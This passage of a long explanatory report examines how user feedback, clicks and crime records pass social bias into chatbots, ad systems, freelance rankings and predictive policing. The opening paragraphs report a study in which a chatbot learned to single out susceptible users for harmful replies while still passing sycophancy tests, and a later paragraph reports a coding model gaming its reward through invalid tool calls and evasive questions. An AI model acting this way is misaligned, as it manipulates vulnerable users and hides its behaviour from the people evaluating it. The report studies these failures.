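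When few users are susceptible to a harmful reply, the model can gain reward from it only if it can tell those users from the rest. Suppose the reply gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one from anyone else. Among users who look alike to the model, it earns a positive average reward only if more than half are susceptible. If 2% of all users are susceptible, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users for the harmful reply to gain reward on average from users who show that clue.

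In the main experiment, the notes gave strong clues by describing susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model could also use clues unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target susceptible users faster than in the main experiment. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could identify susceptible users only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

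Williams and colleagues did not test race, gender or age. But if people in some group were more likely to reward a certain kind of bad advice, a model could learn to use their dialect or interests, like a favourite colour, as a cue for when to give it. The harm would also be hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores.

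The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. Its simulated users were either reliably susceptible or not, while real users are less consistent and may reveal less about themselves. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often this happens in a commercial chatbot.

### How a 70–30 split becomes one answer

Most developers pool everyone's feedback into one reward model, and this can disadvantage a minority even when nobody is susceptible or malicious. Suppose that users compare two styles of reply, A and B, and that 70% prefer A. Reward models commonly use the *Bradley–Terry* formula, which turns a rate of preference into a difference in score:

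score of A − score of B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

So far the reward model has recorded the split accurately. The language model's training then pushes it towards the higher score, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. If β is the strength of that penalty, the fully trained model gives the replies in the ratio

A : B = (starting ratio of A to B) × exp(0.85 / β).

A model that starts by giving A and B equally often ends up giving A 70% of the time if β is 1, matching the users. If β is 0.5, A's share is about 84%. If β is 0.1, the value Williams and colleagues used for a similar setting in their own method, the model gives A over B by roughly 4,800 to 1, or 99.98% of the time. In that last case, training has widened A's lead from 40 points in the data to almost 100 in the model, so it has amplified the users' preference and not just absorbed it. In practice, developers often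 stop training before the model gets that far.

If the model cannot tell users apart, always giving A is a reasonable choice. It satisfies 70% of people, whereas randomly giving A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time would satisfy only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But the people who prefer B never get it. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of users, and 90% of its members prefer B, compared with 15% of the majority, so that overall support for B is still 30%. Once the model is trained to always give A, 85% of the majority get the reply they prefer, but only 10% of the minority do.

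Later feedback may not correct this. If users react to one reply in a thousand, as they do on Meta's chatbot, a ratio of 4,800 to 1 would give the company about one reaction to B for every 4.8 million replies. The company would therefore have little evidence of any change in the minority's preferences or any improvement in B.

Users who leave feedback may also differ from those who don't. Meta found that heart reactions clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so people who use the chatbot for other tasks have less influence on the reward. If a group makes up 20% of users but its members react half as often as everyone else, it supplies about 11% of the reactions.

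OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in its first post-mortem, writing that a single default cannot capture every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. It proposed offering several personalities and more personal settings. This would help people whose tastes are in the minority in the pooled ratings, especially if they choose the setting themselves. But if the model infers what each person wants from clues about them, it relies on the same ability that let Williams and colleagues' model single out susceptible users.

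### Bias by gender, race, politics and dialect

How much this matters depends on whether social groups give different feedback. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them higher on this measure than liberals did.

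The researchers then trained seven language models on balanced sets of ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings instead of men's made replies less toxic by 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on White participants' instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness by nearly 5 points. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the replies, so the results depend partly on its standards. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other a great deal, so no group's model represents a shared view.

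Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining ratings when people disagreed about a reply. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, while training on the majority's verdict cut it by 15.8. Keeping every rating gives the model more examples, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because averaging the ratings into one number per reply cut toxicity by 22.9 points. Majority voting discards the information that some people found a reply much worse than others did. The experiment did not measure whether the outvoted people were happier with the result.

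There is direct evidence that gender bias in feedback reaches the trained model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had models recommend one of two jobs to people whose names and pronouns suggested their gender. One job was held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They changed some of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical job. The more labels they changed, the more stereotypical the recommendations became in models trained with ordinary reward models. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training.

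Gaebler and colleagues got much better results when they replaced the ordinary reward model with a *rubric*, a list of 89 behaviours that a language model scores one by one. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, and with it, biased labels barely changed the recommendations. One item penalises treating comparable people differently because of characteristics such as gender, but it does not record which gender benefits, so the reward cannot directly favour the stereotype. Some other item could still let the bias through if it correlated with stereotypical answers. Because they added the bias artificially and trained the models for a single round, they measured how bias passes from labels to a model, but not how much of it real users supply or whether it grows.

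Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models that developers already use. They used software to convert prompts and replies from White Mainstream English into African American Language, the variety that many Black Americans speak, and checked whether the models still picked the reply that the original data marked as better. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the text was in White Mainstream English, but after the conversion it preferred a reply that gave out a PIN.

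The reward models also favoured answering in White Mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to do the same, whatever the user wanted. The converted text may sound unnatural, which could account for part of the effect. When Mire and colleagues used text that people had written, slightly more of the models preferred the African American Language version than the White Mainstream English one. The drop in accuracy is the stronger finding, although it too comes from converted text. One likely cause is that the preference data contain little African American Language, and little information is available about the annotators.

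*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tried to steer reward models by instructing them to judge as members of particular groups would, and found almost no statistically significant effects. Developers therefore have to correct bias earlier, when they choose whose feedback to collect and how to combine the ratings.

These experiments make it plausible that user feedback carries social bias into chatbots, because different groups give different ratings, models learn from those differences, and training on pooled ratings can exaggerate a majority's preference. However, none of the experiments followed a live product's ratings through retraining and compared the results by group, and the size of the effect in products such as ChatGPT is unknown.

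### What live users catch

Paid annotators follow a company's guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that their judgements may not reflect what ordinary users care about. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to win hearts, the scores from its heart model closely tracked changes in the actual rate of hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. But hearts mostly measure tone, and the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

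Live use can also expose faults in the training. At one stage Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Invalid requests therefore went unpenalised, and Composer began to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Later Composer started responding with clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour is more likely to be caught in live use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice when the model doesn't help them.

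That argument is strongest when users can see the failure. A programmer soon finds out that code doesn't run, but someone given flattery or biased career advice may be satisfied with it. When the people affected by a fault can see it, their feedback can reveal problems that the developer's tests missed. Speakers of African American Language, for example, might give a chatbot more thumbs-down ratings because it keeps misunderstanding them. Those ratings would barely change the overall average, so the developer would have to examine them separately, for instance by comparing conversations in different dialects. It could do this without using the ratings as a reward. In April 2025, user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it decided to withdraw the GPT-4o update that users' ratings had helped to shape.

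## Clicks, ratings and searches used as training labels

Chatbot users rarely rate answers, but people often click on search results, products and posts. Many search engines, online shops, social networks and advertising systems record what each person saw and clicked on, then use these records as training labels, treating a click as interest and no click as a lack of interest.

A click doesn't show why someone clicked. An employer looking up a job applicant might click on an advertisement for criminal records because the applicant's name made them suspicious. Someone else might just be curious, and the applicant might want to see what other people can find. All three clicks produce the same label, so a system that maximises clicks will respond to suspicion as it would to any other preference. The advertisement also usually harms someone other than the person who clicks, and if an applicant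 loses a job because of it, no label records that.

### How two clicks in a thousand can decide what everyone sees

Suppose a seller of public records gives a search engine two ads to run beside people's names. Ad A reads "Looking for this person?" and ad B reads "Has this person been arrested?" When the ads run beside names common in group 1, 1.0% of viewers click A and 1.2% click B. The rates are reversed for names common in group 2.

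The search engine tests each ad 10,000 times beside group 1's names, and on average A gets 100 clicks and B gets 120. If it then keeps only the better performer for each group, everyone who searches for a name from group 1 sees B, the ad that asks about arrest, and nobody who searches for a name from group 2 does. In the test, B received 54.5% of the clicks for group 1 and 45.5% for group 2, a gap of 9 points. The system has amplified this to a gap of 100 points in B's share of the views.

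A system that shifts gradually ends up in nearly the same place. Say both ads start with an equal share of the views, and after each round the system multiplies each ad's share by its click rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After *t* rounds beside group 1's names,

B's share ÷ A's share = (1.2 ÷ 1.0)ᵗ.

B has 55% of the views after one round, 86% after ten and 97% after twenty.

Chance can also put the less popular ad ahead. If each ad were shown 1,000 times, A would be expected to get 10 clicks and B 12, but A would finish ahead about 30% of the time. A system that then stopped showing B would collect no more data on it, so the mistake would go uncorrected.

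### Items that nobody has a chance to click

The search engine in the example at least tested both ads equally. A *recommender system* predicts how likely each person is to click on each item and puts the items with the highest scores at the top, so it usually doesn't test them equally. People can respond only to what they see, so a missing click may mean that someone disliked an item or that it never appeared on their screen. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls this ambiguity *exposure bias* and distinguishes it from *position bias*, which arises because people pay most attention to the top of a list whatever is there.

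Suppose a website lists two equally good plumbers, and each gets a click from 5% of the customers who notice him. Of 1,000 customers, all notice the plumber listed first but only 400 notice the one listed second, so the first gets 50 clicks and the second gets 20. A model that counts clicks will score the first plumber much higher and keep him at the top. If he got that place because early customers preferred his race, he may stay there even if no later customer is prejudiced.

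More accurate predictions would not remove the problem. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even if every score were exactly right, a ranked list would turn small differences in score into large differences in visibility.

*Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* (Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto, 2020) simulated how much a recommender can hide in this way. A model predicted which items were relevant to a user, received labels for the items it displayed, and retrained. The researchers then counted the relevant items that the model scored below 0.5, which a filter would probably hide. When the model displayed only items it expected the user to like, this "blind spot" contained 4% of the relevant items in one set of experiments and 75% in a similar simulation with real rating data, so the size of the problem seems to depend heavily on the data. The simulations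 didn't compare social groups, so they don't show whether some groups' items are hidden more often than others'.

### Advertisements for arrest records, jobs and homes

The invented ads about arrest resemble some real ones. In 2012, a search for the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney brought up an ad suggesting that she had been arrested, although the advertiser had no arrest record for her. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether this happened more often to people with first names given mostly to Black babies. She collected 2,184 full names of real people, with first names that earlier studies had found mostly among Black or mostly among white babies. She searched for each name on Google and on the Reuters website, which carried ads supplied by Google.

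Only one seller of public records, Instant Checkmate, used the word "arrest" in its ads on Reuters. There, 60% of its ads beside Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 48% beside white-identifying names. On Google the figures were 92% and 80%. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

These percentages leave out searches that produced no Instant Checkmate ad. On Google, the groups differed most in how often the company's ads appeared at all. They appeared 366 times for 835 Black-identifying names and 66 times for 1,349 white-identifying names. Advertisers bid on exact names, so this difference could have come from the company's bids, Google's system or both.

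Learning from clicks could explain the difference in wording. According to Sweeney, Google gave every version of an ad the same weight at first, then more often showed the versions that drew more clicks. If people were more likely to click on a question about arrest beside a Black-identifying name, the system would have shown that version more often with such names. But Instant Checkmate could also have supplied different texts for different names, although its founders told Sweeney that it had assigned the same texts to groups of last names. Sweeney had no click data, so her study shows that the ads were skewed but does not establish why.

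Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a Facebook ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries and opened it to all adults. The ad reached over 20% more men than women, but the click data suggest that the system did not learn this skew from users' responses. Women who saw the ad were more likely to click than men (0.167% of views compared with 0.131%), so a system that had learned from those responses should have favoured women. The gap in the number of people reached was also not significantly larger in countries where women had less education, less paid work or fewer equal rights.

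Lambrecht and Tucker's rival explanation is that ads cost more to show to women. Facebook sells each chance to show an ad by auction, and the bids it recommended were about five cents higher for women on average, with the clearest differences between the ages of 25 and 44. An advertiser who sets the same maximum bid for everyone will therefore lose more of the auctions for women. Data from an online shop suggested that other advertisers might pay more to reach women because women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men who did so to put something in their basket. People's behaviour could therefore still affect who hears about a science career, but through their shopping rather than a lack of interest in science.

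The researchers call this explanation "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they couldn't observe the auctions themselves. Their Instagram test also gave different results. Men clicked more often than women (0.59% versus 0.27%), women received only about 14% of the views, and women's clicks cost nearly twice as much. Both price and learning from clicks could have contributed.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, separated the effect of an ad's budget from the effect of its content. They first confirmed that budget affected who saw an ad. When the same Facebook ad was aimed at the same people, its audience was more than 55% men on very low budgets and less than 45% men on high ones. Then they kept the budget, timing and target audience fixed and advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each.

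The audience for the lumber job ads was over 90% male and over 70% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Housing ads also reached different racial mixes, with an estimated white share of 27% for luxury rentals and 49% for cheap houses for sale. Facebook doesn't report the race of an ad's audience, so the researchers estimated it from location by uploading voter lists in which Black and white voters lived in different parts of North Carolina. The job ads all faced the same competition for the same people, so prices alone can't explain why their audiences differed.

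To find out whether viewers' reactions had caused the skew, the team chose photographs that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them almost completely transparent. People saw a white square, but software could still detect the image. Among all American users, the audience was close to 60% men for the invisible "masculine" pictures and about 45% men for the "feminine" ones. Viewers could hardly have reacted differently to identical white squares, so Facebook's software must have used the hidden pictures to predict who would be interested.

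This rules out viewers' reactions to those particular ads as the cause, but doesn't explain where the predictions came from. Facebook said it tracked how people responded to ads, so the software had probably learned from clicks on earlier ads with similar pictures. Ali and colleagues couldn't inspect its training data to check. Like Sweeney and like Lambrecht and Tucker, they also didn't observe a platform become more skewed as it retrained on clicks. As with Tay, Facebook could check for this by giving saved versions of its model the same task.

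### Customers who rate workers

On sites that match customers with freelance workers, the labels are often star ratings and written reviews. *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (Anikó Hannák and colleagues, 2017) examined about 13,500 worker profiles on TaskRabbit, which offers household help, and Fiverr, which offers mostly online services. People judged each worker's race and gender from the profile picture, and the researchers controlled for differences such as experience. Workers judged to be Black tended to have lower ratings, and white women on TaskRabbit had fewer reviews than comparable men. On TaskRabbit, race and gender also correlated with a worker's position in the search results, although the disadvantaged groups varied by city.

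The study shows unequal ratings, but it can't prove that customers were prejudiced, because the researchers had no independent measure of the quality of the work. They also couldn't see how TaskRabbit's ranking used the reviews. If a platform ranks workers by rating, a few prejudiced customers can have a large effect. Suppose two equally good workers would each average 4.85 stars, but one customer in ten gives the Black worker one star less than they would give the white worker. The Black worker then averages 4.75. If the platform recommends only people with at least 4.8 stars, it stops recommending the Black worker to all customers, including the nine in ten who rate both workers equally. With fewer jobs, the worker also has fewer chances to bring the average back up.

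### When people take on the system's bias

Once a system has absorbed people's bias, its output can affect what people believe, and so what they click on next. The psychologists Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio investigated this in their 2022 paper *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*. They searched Google Images for "person" in the main languages of 52 countries and found that the results contained a larger share of men in countries with more gender inequality. This correlation doesn't show whether the cause was clicks, the pictures available online or something else.

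They then tested the effect of such results on nearly 400 Americans, who saw what looked like image search results for four unfamiliar occupations, such as peruker, an old word for a wig-maker. Some saw about 90% men, as in the results for the more unequal countries, and others saw equal numbers of men and women. Beforehand, participants had assumed that people in these jobs were more likely to be men. Those who saw mostly men kept that assumption, while those who saw balanced pictures reversed it. Participants who had seen balanced pictures were also more likely than the others to choose the woman when asked to pick between a man and a woman for such a job.

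The biased pictures therefore mainly preserved an assumption people already held, and the balanced ones produced the larger change. The choice of occupations probably increased the effect, since someone who has never heard of a peruker has little besides the pictures to judge by. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault et al., 2024) used more familiar jobs and found that people who looked up occupations through Google Images ended up with more gender-biased beliefs than people who looked up written descriptions.

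In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot traced a bias from people into a model and back to other people, in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people glanced at groups of twelve faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. The correct answers were evenly split, but the participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers said "sad" 65% of the time, while a model trained on the correct answers showed no such bias.

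New participants then judged the faces, saw the biased model's answer, and could change their own. When the model's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their first judgements also shifted, from about 50% "sad" before they used the model to about 56% while they were using it. Measured from an even split, the bias was 3 percentage points in the first group of people, 15 in the model and 6 in the second group.

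Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the model's did not become significantly more biased, partly because those answers were less biased. The model also had less influence when the researchers presented it as another person. In a separate task with moving dots, an accurate model made people more accurate, so their willingness to learn from a machine can also help them.

Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. About 100 participants picked which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. Among those who saw the generated pictures, white men's share of the choices rose from about 32% to 38%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

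Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had reported a similar effect in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). Volunteers in a simulated medical diagnosis task received recommendations with a systematic error. They repeated the error and kept making it after the recommendations stopped. These studies used different tasks, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

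Some of this may not be prejudice. Someone who sees 85 white men among 100 pictured financial managers and revises their estimate of who does the job is learning from a sample. That is sensible if the sample is representative, so the fault lies with the pictures. But an employer who acts on the mistaken estimate can still treat applicants unfairly. A more serious limitation is that the tasks were short, artificial and of no consequence to the participants. Glickman and Sharot also did not train a second model on the second group's answers, so their results can't show whether the bias would have kept growing, levelled off or faded.

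### What platforms can change, and what it costs

The simplest correction is to record what each person could have clicked on and where it appeared. In the plumber example, the first man got 50 clicks from the 1,000 people who noticed him and the second got 20 from the 400 who noticed him, so both have a click rate of 5%. The platform has to estimate how many people notice each position, typically by shuffling some results at random, which sometimes gives customers a worse list. A more general version weights each record by the inverse of the chance of observing it.

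This repair helps only with bias that comes from the display. If customers really do click less often on Black plumbers, the corrected data will record their prejudice more accurately. In the two-ad example, the search engine had tested both ads equally often, so there is no display bias to correct.

A platform can counter that kind of bias by accepting fewer clicks. If the search engine showed both ads equally often beside every name, its average click rate would fall from 1.2% to 1.1%, a loss of one click per thousand views. Ali and colleagues suggest that platforms could switch off the prediction of interest for some ads and show them to a random sample of the target audience. Job and housing ads are obvious candidates. But if other advertisers still paid more to reach women, auctions alone could skew who sees these ads.

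Meta, which owns Facebook, has instead tried to limit the skew directly. In 2022 it settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. While an ad is running, the system compares the people who see it with those who could have seen it, using

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |share of the eligible audience − share of the ad's actual views|.

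Meta weights the eligible audience by how many ads its members have recently seen. If the weighted audience is half men and half women but 40% of an ad's views go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. The system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the split of views closer to that of the weighted audience. Of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must have a variance of 10% or less by gender, and 81% must meet the same limit by estimated race.

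Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the first independent test of the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They used 36 pairs of ads for things such as hair products, golf and university courses. The ads in each pair were identical except that one was labelled as housing to switch the system on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. In 15 of the 18 pairs that measured gender, variance was already below 5% without the system, so there was less to correct.

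Meta doesn't publish the make-up of the eligible audience, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the results of the ads with the system switched on. This tends to make those ads look closer to the target than they may be, but comparing the paired audiences still shows a substantial change.

Ads with the system switched on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more to reach a given number of people. The system can also make an audience more equal without helping either group. In four of the hair-product ad's six pairs, it reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared.

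Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method. The loss of reach therefore comes partly from how Meta built its system, and other designs could avoid some of it.

Meta could also meet the settlement's targets without much benefit. The targets are based on views rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. Every ad also counts equally, so Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out the 19% of ads with the most views. Using data on political advertising, Imana and colleagues estimated that this could exempt 79% of all views, though they did not find that Meta had done so.

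Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets, and the effect there looked much weaker. The audience for the hair-product ad was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit ad. Baumann notes that Meta later added age to the characteristics the system balances, and the company planned to cover insurance and other financial products from January 2025. The settlement was due to expire in June 2026. It does not apply in Europe, where the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's Defender of Rights both found in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by sex.

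A cap on skew also has to stay in place. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that a single correction may not last, because the feedback that produced the disparity continues and can bring it back.

A platform can limit the effect of biased ratings by no longer using them to rank workers, or by changing the question it asks customers. Tristan Botelho and colleagues studied the second option in *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (2025), using about 70,000 ratings from a North American home-repair platform. Under a five-star system, non-white workers received slightly lower ratings than white workers and earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the platform switched to thumbs up or thumbs down, the racial gaps in ratings and income closed. A customer with a mild prejudice can give good work four stars instead of five, but would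 have to call it bad to give it a thumbs-down. However, a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish an excellent repair from a competent one, so the platform loses information that customers might want and that the best workers could have used to stand out.

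## When the model decides where data is collected

A website that stops displaying an item collects no more clicks on it. Police patrols can leave the same kind of gap in the data, because officers record many offences only where they patrol. If a model uses those records to direct later patrols, it also determines where the next records come from.

*Predictive policing* uses statistics to forecast where crime is likely, so that police can be there beforehand. PredPol, an American company, sold the best-known software of this kind. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses PredPol to explain the difference between *reported* incidents, which members of the public bring to the police, and *discovered* incidents, which officers observe themselves. It contrasts crime with earthquakes, for which similar mathematics works well. Seismographs detect earthquakes wherever they happen, but officers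 can discover incidents only where they are present.

Victims usually report burglaries, but police generally have to discover drug possession themselves. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) therefore treats feedback as a greater concern for offences that officers discover, for instance through stop and search.

It is hard to establish how far real systems depend on discovered incidents. The *Primer* says that PredPol's data included them. But in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) point out that such software is often proprietary, and that it isn't clear whether deployed systems train on arrests or on emergency calls. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) worked out mathematically what would happen if a system learned from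 the patrols it directed.

### One officer and an urn

Imagine an urn that holds one ball for every past crime record, red for area A and black for area B. Each morning an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the officer has a 60% chance of going to A. If the officer finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the other area that day add no balls.

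In this model, the officers' choice of area depends only on the number of records, and the crime rate in each area never changes. Ensign and colleagues also assume that officers find crime at its true rate in any area they visit. The officers are therefore unprejudiced, and any new distortion has to come from the feedback loop.

Mathematicians call this a *Pólya urn*. Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, describes such urns with a *replacement matrix*, a small table of what each draw adds:

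| Officer goes to | Records added for A | Records added for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | a | b |
| B | c | d |

If only visits produce records, *b* and *c* are zero. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, then *a* averages 0.10 and *d* averages 0.11.

Let *x* be A's share of the records, which is also the chance that the officer goes there. An average visit adds *ax* + *c*(1 − *x*) records for A, and (*a* + *b*)*x* + (*c* + *d*)(1 − *x*) records in total. A's share tends to rise if A supplies more than a fraction *x* of the new records, and to fall if it supplies less. The direction therefore depends on the sign of

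f(x) = [ax + c(1 − x)] − x[(a + b)x + (c + d)(1 − x)].

Renlund proves that the share settles at a point where f(x) is zero and the drift on either side pushes the share back toward that point. The one exception is an urn where *a* equals *d* and both *b* and *c* are zero, because f(x) is then zero everywhere.

### Equal crime, but chance decides the patrols

That exception occurs when the two areas have the same crime rate and only visits produce records. Nothing then pulls the share towards a particular value, so where it ends up depends on the starting records and early luck.

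Suppose the urn starts with one record for each area. The next record is equally likely to come from either. If it comes from A, then A has two of the three records, so the following one comes from A with probability 2/3. The chance of two A records in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two B records is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After any number of new records, every possible split is equally likely. In the long run, A's share of patrols is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, so there is a 20% chance that one area will get more than 90% of them, even if both have the same amount of crime.

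With other starting records, the long-run share follows a *Beta distribution*, one of a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters here are the starting counts, and its average is the starting share. If A has 6 records and B has 4, A's long-run share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and B has about a 25% chance of ending up ahead. If the counts are 600 and 400, the average is still 60%, but the standard deviation is only 1.5 points.

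So the split of patrols varies unpredictably when the loop starts with few records and changes little when it starts with many. If earlier prejudice produced the 600 records in A and 400 in B, about 60% of patrols will keep going to A indefinitely, so the urn absorbs the bias but doesn't, on average, amplify it. A lower crime rate only slows the loop, because the urn doesn't change when an officer finds nothing.

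How police count incidents also matters. In Renlund's version, each draw adds *a* balls, and the parameters are the starting counts divided by *a*. If every discovery generates five records, perhaps because officers log each charge separately, then starting counts of 6 and 4 steady the process only as much as 1.2 and 0.8 would if each discovery added one record.

### Ten per cent against eleven

Now let officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Putting these rates into the formula gives

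f(x) = 0.10x − x[0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)] = −0.01x(1 − x).

This is negative for every share between 0 and 1, so A's share drifts towards zero. In the long run almost every patrol goes to B, whatever the starting records were. If patrols were assigned in proportion to the crime rates, A would get 10/21 of them, or 47.6%. Under the loop, a one-point difference in crime rates leads to a difference in patrol shares that approaches 100 points.

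This happens because the urn model counts the crime rate twice. B produces more records per visit, which leads to more visits and still more records. The model never divides discoveries by visits, which would have shown that the rates were nearly the same.

The theorem is correct about the long run, but a city with two areas this similar would never come close to that outcome. Whenever A's records grow by 1%, B's grow by about 1.1%. If each area starts with 100 records, B would reach 60% of patrols after about 134,000 visits and 75% after about 220 million. A police force that made 100 visits a day would need some 6,000 years to get to 75%.

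In this model, using only recent data to get rid of old prejudice makes the loop more dangerous. Deleting old records makes the loop much faster. If the file always holds 200 records and each new one replaces an old one chosen at random, B's share reaches 75% after roughly 22,000 visits, or about seven months at 100 visits a day. Deletion also changes the result for areas with equal crime. Chance eventually removes the last record of one area, and the officer never goes there again. Each area's probability of ending up with all the patrols equals its share of the starting records.

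### Adding residents' reports

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose the true rates are 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B, residents report crimes at those same rates, and the model gives reports and discoveries equal weight. Every day then adds an average of 0.1 reports from A and 0.3 from B, on top of whatever the officer finds:

| Officer goes to | Records added for A | Records added for B |
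|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

A has a quarter of the crime, so it should get 25% of patrols. If it starts with that share, an average day adds 0.125 records for A and 0.525 for B. A's share of the new records is only 19.2%, so its share of patrols falls.

The decline stops when A's share of new records equals its share of existing ones:

x = (0.1 + 0.1x) / (0.7 − 0.2x), or 0.2x² − 0.6x + 0.1 = 0.

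The only solution between 0 and 1 is x = (3 − √7)/2, or about 0.177. A therefore receives 17.7% of patrols, a little over two thirds of what it should. Unlike in the urn with no reports, patrols never stop going to A, because residents' reports keep adding records from A.

The size of the error depends on how much the model relies on reports. A gets 24.0% of patrols if reports count nine times as much as discoveries, and 4.7% if the weights are reversed. It reaches 25% only if the model ignores discoveries. Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports can weaken the runaway effect but can't remove it.

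These figures assume that people in both areas are equally willing to call the police. Suppose instead that both areas have a true rate of 0.2, but residents report only half of the crimes in A and all of those in B. The reports then arrive at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and A's share of patrols settles at one third instead of one half. Officers find crime equally often in both places, but their discoveries neither enlarge nor correct the distortion in the reports. A neighbourhood whose residents distrust the police could get fewer patrols than its crime rate warrants, and one whose residents call about trivial matters could get more.

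### The urn on Oakland's figures

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn on figures for drug crime in Oakland, California, the city that Lum and Isaac had used for an earlier simulation. They compared areas in which the police records and the estimated amount of crime were far apart:

| Area | Starting police records | Estimated crimes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 609 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 379 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.36 |

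Area 1 had 87 times as many records as area 3, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated crime.

If area 1 shares patrols only with area 2, it should receive 3.69/(3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7%, of them, and 61.0% if it shares them only with area 3. Without a correction, its share converges to 100% in both cases.

When area 1 is paired with area 2, it starts with 61.6% of their combined records. This is fairly close to the correct figure, so the loop causes nearly all of the eventual error. When area 1 is paired with area 3, it starts with 98.9%, so most of the error is there before the model makes its first decision, and the loop mainly prevents the record from improving.

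The test is a calculation from real starting figures rather than a record of what Oakland's police did, and it gives little indication of how quickly patrols would shift. If the department kept every record, area 1 would need about 280,000 visits to go from 61.6% to 90% of the patrols it shares with area 2. The area with the higher crime rate eventually gets all the patrols, but the estimates of those rates are uncertain. A more detailed simulation, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), did find patrols in Baltimore less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day.

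### Discarding records to correct the count

Ensign and colleagues' remedy changes only the data that goes into the model, so a police department could apply it without knowing how the software works. The department leaves out some of the crimes that officers discover, discarding more of them from areas that officers patrol more often.

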